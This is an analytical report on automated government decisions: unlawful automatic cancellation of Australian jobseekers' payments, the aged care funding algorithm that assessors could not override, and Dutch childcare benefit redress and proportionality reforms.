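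Carney raises a different objection, that risk-based frameworks misread welfare. One reason to agree is that the agency rates its own system before launch, when it is confident the system will work. In 2015 officials could have described Robodebt as a letter inviting people to confirm their income online, and rated it low risk. The harm came from sending that letter to hundreds of thousands of people who had little money and no payslips. Carney also wants broader measures, including new regulatory bodies and oversight that does not wait for complaints.

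The government does not oppose a general law in principle. It argues that a good one takes time and that hard questions remain, such as which judgements a computer should ever be allowed to make. But it finished consulting on those questions in January 2025, and in 2026 it settled one of them for the NDIS in about three months, with a bill introduced in May that received royal assent in August.

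## Why were jobseekers' payments cancelled automatically after the law required human judgement?

Jobseekers' payments were still cancelled automatically because the agencies changed neither their software nor their instructions to staff when the law changed. Until April 2022, an official who found that someone had persistently failed to meet the conditions of their benefit, without a reasonable excuse, had to reduce or cancel it. Parliament then gave officials a choice, but for almost 27 months the software went on cancelling payments as if officials had none.

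### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

Australian jobseekers on income support must meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has governed what happens when they don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework, and Services Australia pays the benefits and imposes the penalties. Private employment companies contracted by DEWR, known as providers, manage about 70 per cent of jobseekers. The rest report online and are not subject to the financial penalties.

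A person can move through three zones, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains:

1. **Green Zone.** Everyone starts here. When someone misses an obligation, the provider decides whether they had a valid reason, such as illness. If not, the provider records a demerit and the person enters the Warning Zone.
2. **Warning Zone.** After the third demerit, the provider interviews the person to check whether the job plan asks too much of them. After the fifth, a Services Australia official makes the same check. People who cannot meet the plan return to the Green Zone with no demerits, and the others enter the Penalty Zone.
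3. **Penalty Zone.** When the provider reports another failure, a Services Australia official decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. The first failure without one costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

Software compares each reported failure with the person's record, for example to see whether they were exempt that day. It suspends the payment of anyone in the Penalty Zone as soon as they commit a failure, before an official has looked at the case. Until July 2024, it also cancelled the payment when an official recorded the third failure.

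In 2025, JobSeeker Payment, the main unemployment benefit, paid most people between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, while the estimated poverty line for a single adult was A$978. Cancellation therefore cost someone who was already poor at least A$1,430.

### From "must" to "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act contains the power to cancel payments. Before 8 April 2022, it provided that the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment if the person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An amending Act replaced "must" with "may".

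This meant officials had to consider whether losing the payment was the right response in the person's circumstances, as well as the person's excuse for missing the obligation. The government's explanatory memorandum said that officials could decide against a penalty if it would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response to the person's failure". It gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

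Suppose that person had overslept, and it was their third failure in the Penalty Zone. Oversleeping is probably not a reasonable excuse, so under the old law the official had to cancel the payment. Under the new law the official could decide that taking away four weeks' income made no sense, since the person had turned up by the afternoon.

The computer system did not let officials decide separately whether to cancel a payment. If an official accepted a jobseeker's excuse, they recorded it and the payment continued. Otherwise they recorded the failure, and the software cancelled the payment immediately. An official who wanted to keep paying someone without a valid excuse would have had to accept an excuse they did not believe.

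DEWR and Services Australia told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that they had made no changes to their policies, procedures or software after the law changed, so the work instructions still described the old law. Neither the software nor the staff using it made the discretionary judgement that the new law required. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

### Which part of the human check failed

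These officials had more authority than anyone Michigan's claimants or Arkansas's patients could turn to. They spoke to the jobseeker, could contact the provider, and could stop a penalty by accepting an excuse. Between April 2022 and July 2024 they rejected 27 per cent of the 18,170 reported failures they investigated, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

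Of the four conditions for real human authority, the power to change the result failed most plainly. Parliament had granted officials this power, but they could not use it on their screens. Adding a button would not have been enough, because nobody had told the officials that the law now required them to consider a second question.

The other two conditions were only partly met. Officials could hear the person's account, but the providers' notes they relied on were often thin and generic. Although the official acted before the cancellation, the software had already suspended the payment.

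DEWR later reviewed all 985 cancellations, which had affected 964 people, and decided to compensate those who would have kept their payment if an official had applied the discretion lawfully. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, about two thirds. The reviewers had hindsight and were under public scrutiny, so they may have been more generous than an official would have been in 2022. Even if they were, human judgement would probably have changed the outcome for hundreds of people.

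### How two agencies missed one word

DEWR had instructed its own lawyers to draft the amendment, and told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the aim was to "better reflect existing practice and procedures". The amendment was meant to support Services Australia's practice of sometimes restoring a payment soon after cancelling it, when a reasonable excuse came to light. The explanatory memorandum therefore said that processes would not change, even though it described a much wider discretion. DEWR followed its original intention instead of the words Parliament enacted, which officials have to apply.

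The department's policy staff and lawyers did not check their assumptions with each other. The policy staff assumed the lawyers knew that the software cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers, who said afterwards that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions", assumed the policy staff understood that the law now required human judgement.

Services Australia came close to finding the problem a year before the law took effect. In April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must", and said it was "critically important" for the agencies to meet. They met four days later. DEWR repeated that it did not intend to change any process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. The Ombudsman found no record of how its concerns had been resolved. Unlike in Robodebt, there is no sign that anyone concealed a legal warning. Services Australia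 accepted DEWR's account of what it intended, when it needed to know what the new wording required.

Both agencies had quality checks that could not have caught this mistake. DEWR tested whether the software followed the business rules, which it did, but the rules were out of date. Services Australia looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but its staff believed that the legislation supported automatic cancellation. To find the error, someone had to compare the Act with what happened after an official recorded a failure.

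### Seventeen months to notice, ten to stop

External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, about 17 months after the law changed, while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice on it and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning, and received the final advice that September.

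The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. But he thought the draft advice gave the department enough certainty to act in March. By continuing, it left jobseekers to bear the consequences of its legal uncertainty. A pause would have done the government very little harm, since it could have reimposed lawful penalties later, but a person without rent money could not wait for a final opinion.

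DEWR did not announce the pause. It briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November 2024, and its secretary gave the Senate the figure of 964 people the following February. That month, Services Australia wrote to a jobseeker warning that another failure might lead to cancellation, although those cancellations had stopped seven months earlier. A further 45 people lost payments automatically after DEWR had decided to pause cancellations. Those cases fell under a different section, 42AM, which covers people who do not "reconnect" with their provider within four weeks of being told to. DEWR paused cancellations under that section in September 2024. It did not pause the one-week and two-week penalties until March 2025, although the change from "must" to "may" applied to them too.

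The software also had ordinary faults, two of which kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. The repairs introduced another, which applied 99 wrong penalties to 73 people. Better discretion at the final step would have helped only some of these people, because an official judging a third failure would normally assume that the person belonged in the Penalty Zone. In June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte, which DEWR had hired to examine the system, reported that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

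### The safeguard that nobody made

The Act that created the discretion also required the department's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, binding rules for technology in employment services. The framework had to cover natural justice (the right to a fair hearing and an unbiased decision-maker), human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility. Parliament added the requirement after advocates warned about automation, but did not set a deadline.

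DEWR drafted a framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt royal commission reported, the secretary postponed the framework so that it would match the general law on automated decisions that the government was considering in response. That law still does not exist. The Ombudsman replied that the secretary could have made the framework and revised it later.

It is less certain that the framework would have prevented the unlawful cancellations. The Ombudsman thought the framework's quality assurance requirements could have reduced the risk. But DEWR said that its draft mostly put existing protections into law, and the error had gone undetected under those protections. A framework would have helped if it had required the department to test its software against the Act as well as the business rules.

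### What happened before an official saw the case

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, in December 2025, examined the decisions that had put people in the Penalty Zone. Providers had made most of these decisions, and the agencies often found them wrong. Services Australia assessed 3,820 people with providers between July and September 2024 and found that 51 per cent could not meet the plans their providers had set. DEWR reviewed providers' reports of failures over a two-year period and removed almost one in five.

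Not all of this shows carelessness by providers. In about 60 per cent of the cases where Services Australia found a person unable to meet the plan, the main reason was information the person had only just disclosed. Some people will tell an official about an illness or violence at home that they kept from an employment consultant. But the Ombudsman found that providers kept poor records, so people may have already told them some of this information. In the examples he reviewed, the outcome depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves to an official they had never met.

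People had few ways to object before their payments were cancelled. Services Australia does not review demerits and sends anyone who disputes one back to the provider or DEWR. People cannot appeal against a finding that they are capable of meeting their plan, and that finding puts them in the Penalty Zone. They could appeal against a cancellation, but the template letter said only that they had no reasonable excuse, not why the official thought so.

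First Nations people made up 46 per cent of the people whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16 per cent of those using providers' services. The report does not establish why. Nearly a quarter of the 964 people had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

Suspensions affected far more people than cancellations. In 2023–24, providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people, while 6,895 people received a financial penalty. A suspended person normally gets the money back after reconnecting, but may miss a rent payment in the meantime. Jobseekers in the Green and Warning Zones have five business days to respond before a suspension takes effect. The Ombudsman recommended giving people in the Penalty Zone the same five days, because officials had rejected more than a quarter of the failures reported against people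 in that zone.

### Paying people back

By 1 December 2025 the government had paid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 on average. That is close to four weeks' benefit, so most of them probably got back little more than the system had withheld. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. DEWR argued that the government's compensation scheme required it to consider what each person had actually lost. The Ombudsman answered that all 964 people had lost income through an unlawful decision, whatever a lawful decision-maker might have done. People whom DEWR refused compensation had to produce evidence about events up to three years earlier, much as Robodebt's victims had to find old payslips. DEWR's first letter to them did not include the cancellation date.

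The department has since widened compensation to other cancellations. People who lost payments under section 42AM between 7 December 2020 and 31 December 2025 may be eligible, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*. That period ends more than a year after the pause began, which suggests that some payments still stopped during the pause. In October 2026, DEWR began inviting claims in batches, using its own records to identify those most likely to qualify. These people don't have to discover the error themselves, but they still have to apply.

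Economic Justice Australia, a group of community legal centres, estimates from its own analysis that the system unlawfully cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people. The Ombudsman's reports cover 964 people.

### Restarting the system

In August 2026 the department's secretary set out a staged return to lawful administration. *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026) reported that DEWR and Services Australia now had a protocol on who does what when the law changes, and were testing and mapping the processes that affect people's payments. The protocol addresses the mistake of 2021 if someone uses it to check how the software will handle each change in the law's wording.

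Section 42AF(2) remains paused, and Duggan expects it to resume in the first quarter of 2027. The government has promised human involvement in key parts of the process, and discretion "where required by law". The department must therefore still work out what the law requires, which it got wrong in 2022.

Cancellations under section 42AM resumed on 26 October 2026, along with suspensions for refusing work. DEWR has rewritten its notices to explain what the person has to do, by when, and how to seek a review. Duggan also promised software changes and better guidance for decision-makers. But the Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, claims that the restored rules allow the government to cancel payments "without human oversight". Clearer notices would help people who read them in time, but they do not ensure that an official considers the case before someone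 who misses a deadline loses income.

The restored power is also the larger one. Before the pause, the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments under it in a single year, according to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), a joint statement by five organisations. All five sit on the department's reference group, and they say the department has not answered their questions about whether the system is lawful. They want the whole framework abolished, so they would probably have opposed any restart, but their complaint about the timing does not depend on that position. DEWR began cancelling payments again while it was still considering responses to its September 2026 consultation on a draft of the Digital Protections Framework.

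## Why could Australian aged care assessors not overrule the algorithm?

Australian aged care assessors could not overrule the algorithm because the law gave them no power to replace its results. An assessor who had interviewed an older person and thought the result was wrong could not change it, though the older person could ask for a review. The government had left human judgement out of both the rules and the software, whereas in the jobseeker cases Parliament had asked for it and the agencies left it out of the software.

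### From an interview to a yearly budget

Support at Home, a federal program that began on 1 November 2025, pays for cleaning, meals, gardening and other help for older people who live at home. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Clinical assessors do the comprehensive assessments and non-clinical assessors do the home support assessments, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). The questions cover physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs, and combine 11 established assessment tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

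Two algorithms process the answers. One assigns a funding class, from level 1 at A$10,731 a year to level 8 at A$78,106. It follows fixed rules, as the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* notes, so two people with identical answers get the same class. The other assigns a priority, which determines how long the person waits for the money. At the end of June 2026, people with urgent priority waited up to a month, those with medium priority five to six months, and those with standard priority seven to eight, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026).

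A mistake by either algorithm can be serious. According to Hindustan Times, a classification one level too low costs between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) recounts a family's complaint to the Commonwealth Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

After the assessor finishes, an official called an assessment delegate reviews the file, but the delegate cannot replace the class or the priority either. Assessors still help prepare the support plan and approve some services, but only within the limits that the software's result sets. Their position is much like that of the Arkansas nurses who filled in a questionnaire but could not change the hours of care.

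### How the override disappeared

The government removed assessors' power to override the algorithm's results, against expert advice according to Hindustan Times. Aged Care Guide (2026) reports that the government had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates about the removal, a fact that emerged at a Senate estimates hearing, where senators question officials.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing was still settling how to explain the change 18 days before the launch. Its *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show that on 14 October 2025 an official sent colleagues an email headed "Dot points on override" and marked it as highly important.

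The department's user guide told assessors that they could not override the classification, citing rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules. Paul Scarr, an opposition senator on the committee that scrutinises such rules, found that rule 81-10 did not mention overriding. He told the Senate in March that nobody had suggested to the committee that guidelines would forbid overrides (Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*). His complaint about how Parliament came to approve the rules is fair, but officials have only the powers that the law gives them. If a rule assigns a class to a set of answers without providing for exceptions, assessors must apply that class.

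The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, also concluded that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the algorithm's results. He wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework", as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

### What a review can change

Someone who disagrees with a result can ask the department for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which generally has to apply the same Act and rules as the department. The tribunal can find that an assessor recorded something wrongly. But if the recorded answers are right and the formula gives them too little weight, the tribunal would probably have to accept the class the rules produce.

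If an assessor records that a woman with dementia falls occasionally when she actually falls twice a week, a reviewer can correct the answer, and the software may then place her higher. But if the assessor recorded the falls correctly and the formula underestimates how much supervision a person with dementia needs after a fall, the reviewer has no wrong answer to correct.

Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers varied or set aside 132 decisions and affirmed 92, so they changed 59 per cent of those they decided. A further 215 requests were withdrawn, and in 102 the applicant had no legal standing. The 59 per cent is not an error rate for the whole system, because people with a doubtful result are more likely to ask for a review. It also doesn't measure how many people ended up with more money.

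The department had received 834 requests for internal review by the middle of 2026. The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a statement by an opposition party, says requests rose nearly six-fold in a year. Still, only about six in every thousand people assessed requested a review, assuming assessors completed about 130,000 assessments in the program's first eight months, in line with their 2024–25 pace of more than 200,000 a year. Many of the others were presumably content, but Hindustan Times notes that people often do not know how the software reached their result, which makes it hard to tell whether they have grounds to object.

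### Why the government wanted a fixed result

The department argued that aged care funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. The budget argument has some force. Neighbouring funding levels are on average about A$9,600 a year apart, so moving one person up a level would typically cost the government about as much as giving a level 1 package to someone in the queue, whom the assessor would never meet and who would wait longer as a result.

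That trade-off exists only if the money would otherwise run out. *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, published by the news aggregator Head Topics, says more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June. Yet Centre Alliance MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers, who had expanded more slowly than he expected. If he was right, staff were scarcer than money, and giving one person a more generous class might still have reduced another person's hours of care.

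An older person's funding should also not depend on which assessor visits, and barring overrides removes one way that it could. But assessors can still record different answers. If one records that a frail man can shower alone and another records that he needs help, the same formula may give him two different classes.

### What the trials tested

The department defended the IAT by saying that assessors had tried its questions in 22,000 live trials in 2023, and that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 had informed changes to the classification algorithm. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) live trial final report 2023* (2024) describes a trial of a prototype between 17 April and 28 July 2023. Anderson objected that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The government's public statements had given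 the impression that the trials and consultations concerned the current version, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian report.

Aged Care Guide reports a more damaging admission, also from Senate estimates, that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Both accounts can be true, because assessors can test whether questions are clear without anyone testing whether the resulting funding class covers enough care.

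To test that, researchers would have to assess many people, record the care they then received, and see whether it kept them well. Hindustan Times found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts used the answers on the form to estimate how much support someone would need, and experts can disagree. Errors in the 11 assessment tools also add up. For illustration, if each tool gave the wrong result for one person in 20, and the errors were independent, 43 per cent of people would have at least one error in their assessment. Many of those errors would be too small to change a person's class, but an accurate questionnaire can still produce an inaccurate total.

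Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the tool, felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. Scarr read the Senate a passage in which a designer, evidently Henderson, called the scoring "absolutely ridiculously simplistic" and said that barring assessors from overriding it was the worst thing the government did. Her objection carries weight because she favoured structured assessment and wanted the questionnaire to inform a clinician's decision.

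Other critics had examples rather than a general test. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had given the government more than 150 cases of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). Providers earn more when their clients have larger budgets, so they have an interest in finding underestimates. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, has no such obvious motive for its criticism in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026). The disease can destroy a person's strength within months, so a long wait on the wrong level is especially harmful.

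### What the Ombudsman found

Anderson's office began investigating complaints about the assessments in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported at the time that the office was not directly investigating the algorithm. In his report, published on 26 October, Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that a reasonable person would lack confidence that it was fair and consistent.

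Anderson also criticised the secrecy of the tool, which he called a "technological black box". The public could not learn how the answers led to a result. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before his report. He welcomed this but thought it was still unclear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). That is a sensible test for software with fixed rules, because an outsider with the complete rules and one person's answers should be able to work out the class by hand.

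He also found that the department had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 of the Robodebt royal commission. The finding on 17.1 is hard to dispute, since the department could have published its rules and explained them in plain language without any new law. The finding on 17.2 is harsh, because that recommendation asked the government as a whole to consider a body to audit automated decisions, and a health department could not have set one up alone.

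The department had also supervised assessors poorly. In December 2024 it awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to assessment organisations. Anderson found that it had not ensured that these organisations met the contracts' quality-control requirements, or checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. The department also made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

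His ten recommendations include a thorough review of the law on needs assessments and of the rules behind the algorithm, clearer information about how to seek a review, and stronger audits. Another recommendation is legislation that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, said the government would consider the report carefully.

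Anderson did not test whether the results were clinically right or how often they were wrong, so the error rate is unknown. The 834 requests, the 150 examples and the 59 per cent success rate on review show that errors happen, but not whether the system misjudges one person in a hundred or one in five.

### The override bill and the government's alternative

The government made several small changes before it accepted that anyone should be able to override a result. Delegates were allowed to return a completed assessment to the assessor if they saw errors. The government also made an exception for people with motor neurone disease and introduced a temporary arrangement for assessing some people twice. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, argued that a tool that worked would not need such exceptions.

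Returning a file corrects a mistaken answer, but an assessor who thinks the class is too low and can change only the answers may be inclined to describe the person as a little frailer than they are. The older person would get the right budget from a false record, and such records would mislead staff who later used them to improve the algorithm.

In June 2026 Ruston brought forward a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors change a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, require notices to explain decisions better, and allow people assessed since 1 November 2025 to have a backdated reassessment. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it, and One Nation supported it. The Senate passed it on 2 July with only Labor, the governing party, voting against.

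That morning Rae had promised a different solution. Delegates would be able to refer a case to the System Governor, who is the head of the health department and could then use discretion. Rae expected this to help a "small number of people" (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The bill's supporters said the government had timed the promise to soften a defeat it knew was coming.

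Rae also said that the bill would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and add about five months to waiting times. Egan called the claims unsubstantiated. As a yearly cost, A$6 billion is implausible, because it would pay to move more than 600,000 people up one level at the average funding difference between levels, and only about 390,000 people had ongoing packages at the end of June. Spread over four years, it would still pay to move about 156,000 people, or 40 per cent of package holders. Backdated reassessments would add some cost, but the estimate could hold only if assessors overrode the tool, or the tool was wrong, on a huge scale.

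The bill then went to the House of Representatives, where Labor, which has a majority, shut down debate on it in August. Labor senator Anita Green had argued in July that an "unfettered discretion" would undermine fairness and slow people's access to care.

On 16 October the government announced further details of its own route, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding classes and priorities, and plans to publish the review in the first half of 2027.

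In late November, a Senate committee on Support at Home published an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) confirms that the committee wants clinicians to be able to override the algorithms. The conclusion was no surprise, since the committee's chair, Penny Allman-Payne, is the Greens' spokesperson for older people and had supported the bill. The government does not have to accept the recommendation.

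### Does a referral give the assessor authority?

The three proposals differ in who can change a result and when.

| | Government's referral route | Senate bill | Ombudsman's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the result | Head of the department, after a delegate refers the case | Qualified assessor | Assessment delegate |
| Ground for changing it | Exceptional or "extenuating" circumstances | Tool has underestimated needs or priority | Result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests |
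| Position in late November 2026 | Due to open in January 2027 | Passed the Senate, stalled in the House | "Noted" by the department |

A referral lets the delegate ask for a different result, but only the department can change it, and the department has not met the older person and has to rely on what the assessor wrote. This is still an improvement, because until now nobody could set aside a result that followed correctly from the answers. It could work well if the department replied within days and usually trusted the clinician.

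The number of cases may prevent that. If delegates referred 1 per cent of 200,000 assessments a year, the department would receive about eight cases every working day. At 5 per cent it would receive 40. The head of a department cannot personally study 40 cases a day, so either other officials would have to decide them or the department would have to limit referrals by interpreting "exceptional" strictly. Staff under pressure would have a reason to interpret it that way, and assessors would soon learn which cases were not worth sending.

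The word "exceptional" also covers only one kind of mistake, where someone has a rare combination of illnesses that the formula's designers did not foresee. But a fixed formula produces the same error in every similar case. If it gives too little weight to dementia, thousands of people with dementia will have budgets that are too low, and none of them will be exceptional. Only a change to the formula would help them all, and that is the job of the independent review. Until the review reports, a delegate with the power to override could at least correct the cases they handle.

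### Would an override bring inconsistency back?

Letting assessors overrule the tool would make decisions less consistent to some extent. Assessors differ in training and temperament, and families who argue well might get more than families who do not. The bill would make this worse in one respect, because it allows changes only where the tool has underestimated someone's needs. Every override would therefore raise spending or priority, and an assessor who wanted to be kind would face no opposing pressure.

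Anderson's version of the override is more limited than the "unfettered" power that Green attacked. A delegate would need a clinical reason or one based on the applicant's interests, and would not be the assessor who had just visited the applicant at home. The department could require written reasons and compare how often each assessment organisation overrides the tool. If one organisation changed 2 per cent of results and another 20 per cent, officials could review a sample of files from both. Frequent overrides for one illness would suggest a fault in the formula. The department now has to piece together that information from complaints.

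The finding about qualifications strengthens the government's case for caution, because it would be unwise to let assessors set aside a result on clinical grounds if nobody has checked that they are clinicians. But assessors' answers already determine the funding class, so an unqualified assessor can produce a wrong budget without overriding anything.

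## What did the Netherlands and the European Union change?

The Netherlands ended all-or-nothing recovery of childcare benefits in 2019 and has since let officials and judges weigh the harm a decision causes. European Union law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and from December 2027 it will require that people can override high-risk AI systems. The European rules would have prevented only some of what happened to the Dutch parents.

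### From all or nothing to proportion

The 2024 inquiry committee gave parliament examples of small mistakes that had cost parents their whole childcare benefit, including a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate and a missing name for the child (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024). Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* describes Gerda Deceuninck, who in 2010 declared an extra half hour of care to make up for a week in which she had declared too little. The tax office called this fraud and demanded that she repay all the childcare money at €1,500 a month, which was more than she earned.

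Under the Council of State's October 2019 judgment, the mother in the earlier example would owe €273, not €10,000. Parliament passed the general hardship clause in 2020, and amendments that took effect in 2021 wrote proportionality into the benefits Act.

In February 2022 the Council of State began to test whether a decision was suitable, necessary and balanced. Before then, it had checked little more than whether the decision was arbitrary. In March 2023 it accepted that a judge may depart from a binding statutory rule when a case has special circumstances that the legislature did not consider.

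Officials who handle other benefits may waive recovery of a debt for "urgent reasons", but judges had long read this exception narrowly. In April 2024 the inquiry committee asked officials and judges to use it more often. Later that month the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for most social security cases, widened the exception by requiring agencies to consider their own part in causing the debt. Dutch News reports that the UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits, still wanted legislation to give its staff more scope.

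The committee also called for reform of the General Administrative Law Act, which governs how agencies treat people. The government put a draft out for consultation in 2024. It would require agencies to serve the public, extend the proportionality test and make mistakes easier to correct. Until such a bill becomes law, much of the wider proportionality test rests on court rulings that later judges could narrow.

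In June 2026 the Dutch benefits agency started sending parents provisional awards that show the figures used to calculate them, according to a letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications. Parents can now spot errors in the recorded hours or hourly rate before they lead to debts.

### Redress for the parents

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Victims get back what the tax authority wrongly reclaimed, plus damages of 25 per cent of the amount they lost and €500 for every half year between the first bad news and the decision on their claim. The minimum is €30,000.

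Suppose the tax authority wrongly took €10,000 from a mother, and her troubles lasted eight years. Her damages are €2,500 plus €500 for each of the 16 half-years, or €10,500. With the refund, the total is €20,500, which is below the minimum award, so she receives the minimum instead. About 61 per cent of recognised parents were awarded €30,000 or less. The average was about €40,400, and 1,864 parents were awarded more than €90,000.

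The assessment also shows that reviewers can recognise more victims when they have more time. Staff first made a quick check of each claim, then a full assessment in which they studied the records year by year and heard the parent's account. The full assessment identified about 14,740 parents as victims whom the quick check had not recognised, a third of everyone recognised. In March 2026, official answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, put the number of these parents at 14,805.

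By February 2026, almost all the parents had a decision, but about 7,400 were contesting theirs, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). The agency at least partly upheld 37 per cent of the objections it ruled on.

Compensation for further losses, such as a house or a job, is much slower. In March 2026 about 9,000 parents were waiting for the committee that assesses such losses individually, and Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) estimated that the queue would take 15 years to clear. The government asked them to choose one of two faster routes that pay standard amounts, either the online service MijnHerstel or the SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien where parents tell their story in person.

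Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that four in five parents chose the foundation. In September 2026 the foundation was closing about 300 claims a month, but it needed to close at least 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027. At 300 a month it would close about 4,500 claims in the remaining 15 months, and it had about 7,250 in hand in the summer. Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reported that by October the government was expected to miss the target.

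Dutch law normally lets people claim a penalty payment when an agency decides too late. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these payments no longer made the redress agency decide on time. The State Secretary for Finance, Sandra Palmen, conceded in July that the system for assessing further losses had not complied with the law. Parents who think the standard amounts are too low can ask for an individual calculation, but they have to make a plausible case that the affair caused the loss and for the amount. The state cannot know what a family lost without asking, but this means that people who got into trouble over missing paperwork need paperwork again.

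More than 4,000 victims of the childcare benefits scandal were waiting for municipal help with housing, debt and health, according to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*. In Amsterdam the average wait was 15 months for children and young people and nine months for parents. In October the government sent parliament a bill that would set deadlines for this support, according to Enneking (2026), *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*.

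### Did the state compensate too many people?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims of the benefits scandal. NRC relied on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If NRC is right, almost half of the parents recognised as victims should not have qualified.

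The dispute is partly about whether the tax authority wrote to parents before stopping their benefits. The redress agency could recognise a parent if officials had stopped the benefit without an individual assessment. One sign of this was a lack of evidence that the tax authority had written to the parent first. Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the mailing records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent answered. She added that nobody could identify the parents recognised for this reason without reassessing everyone, which she refused to do.

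Her refusal costs public money and may be unfair to those who suffered most and are still waiting. But with a new assessment, tens of thousands of families would have to prove their case again. The dispute also makes the recognition figures a less reliable measure of harm, including those the agency used to compare parents selected by the risk model with parents selected in other ways.

### The children

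By early 2024, the count of children the courts had removed from affected families had reached 3,104, Dutch News reports. Of 722 families that had asked for help, 30 had won longer visits and 23 had their children home again. Like the earlier counts, this total of 3,104 does not show how many removals the debts caused.

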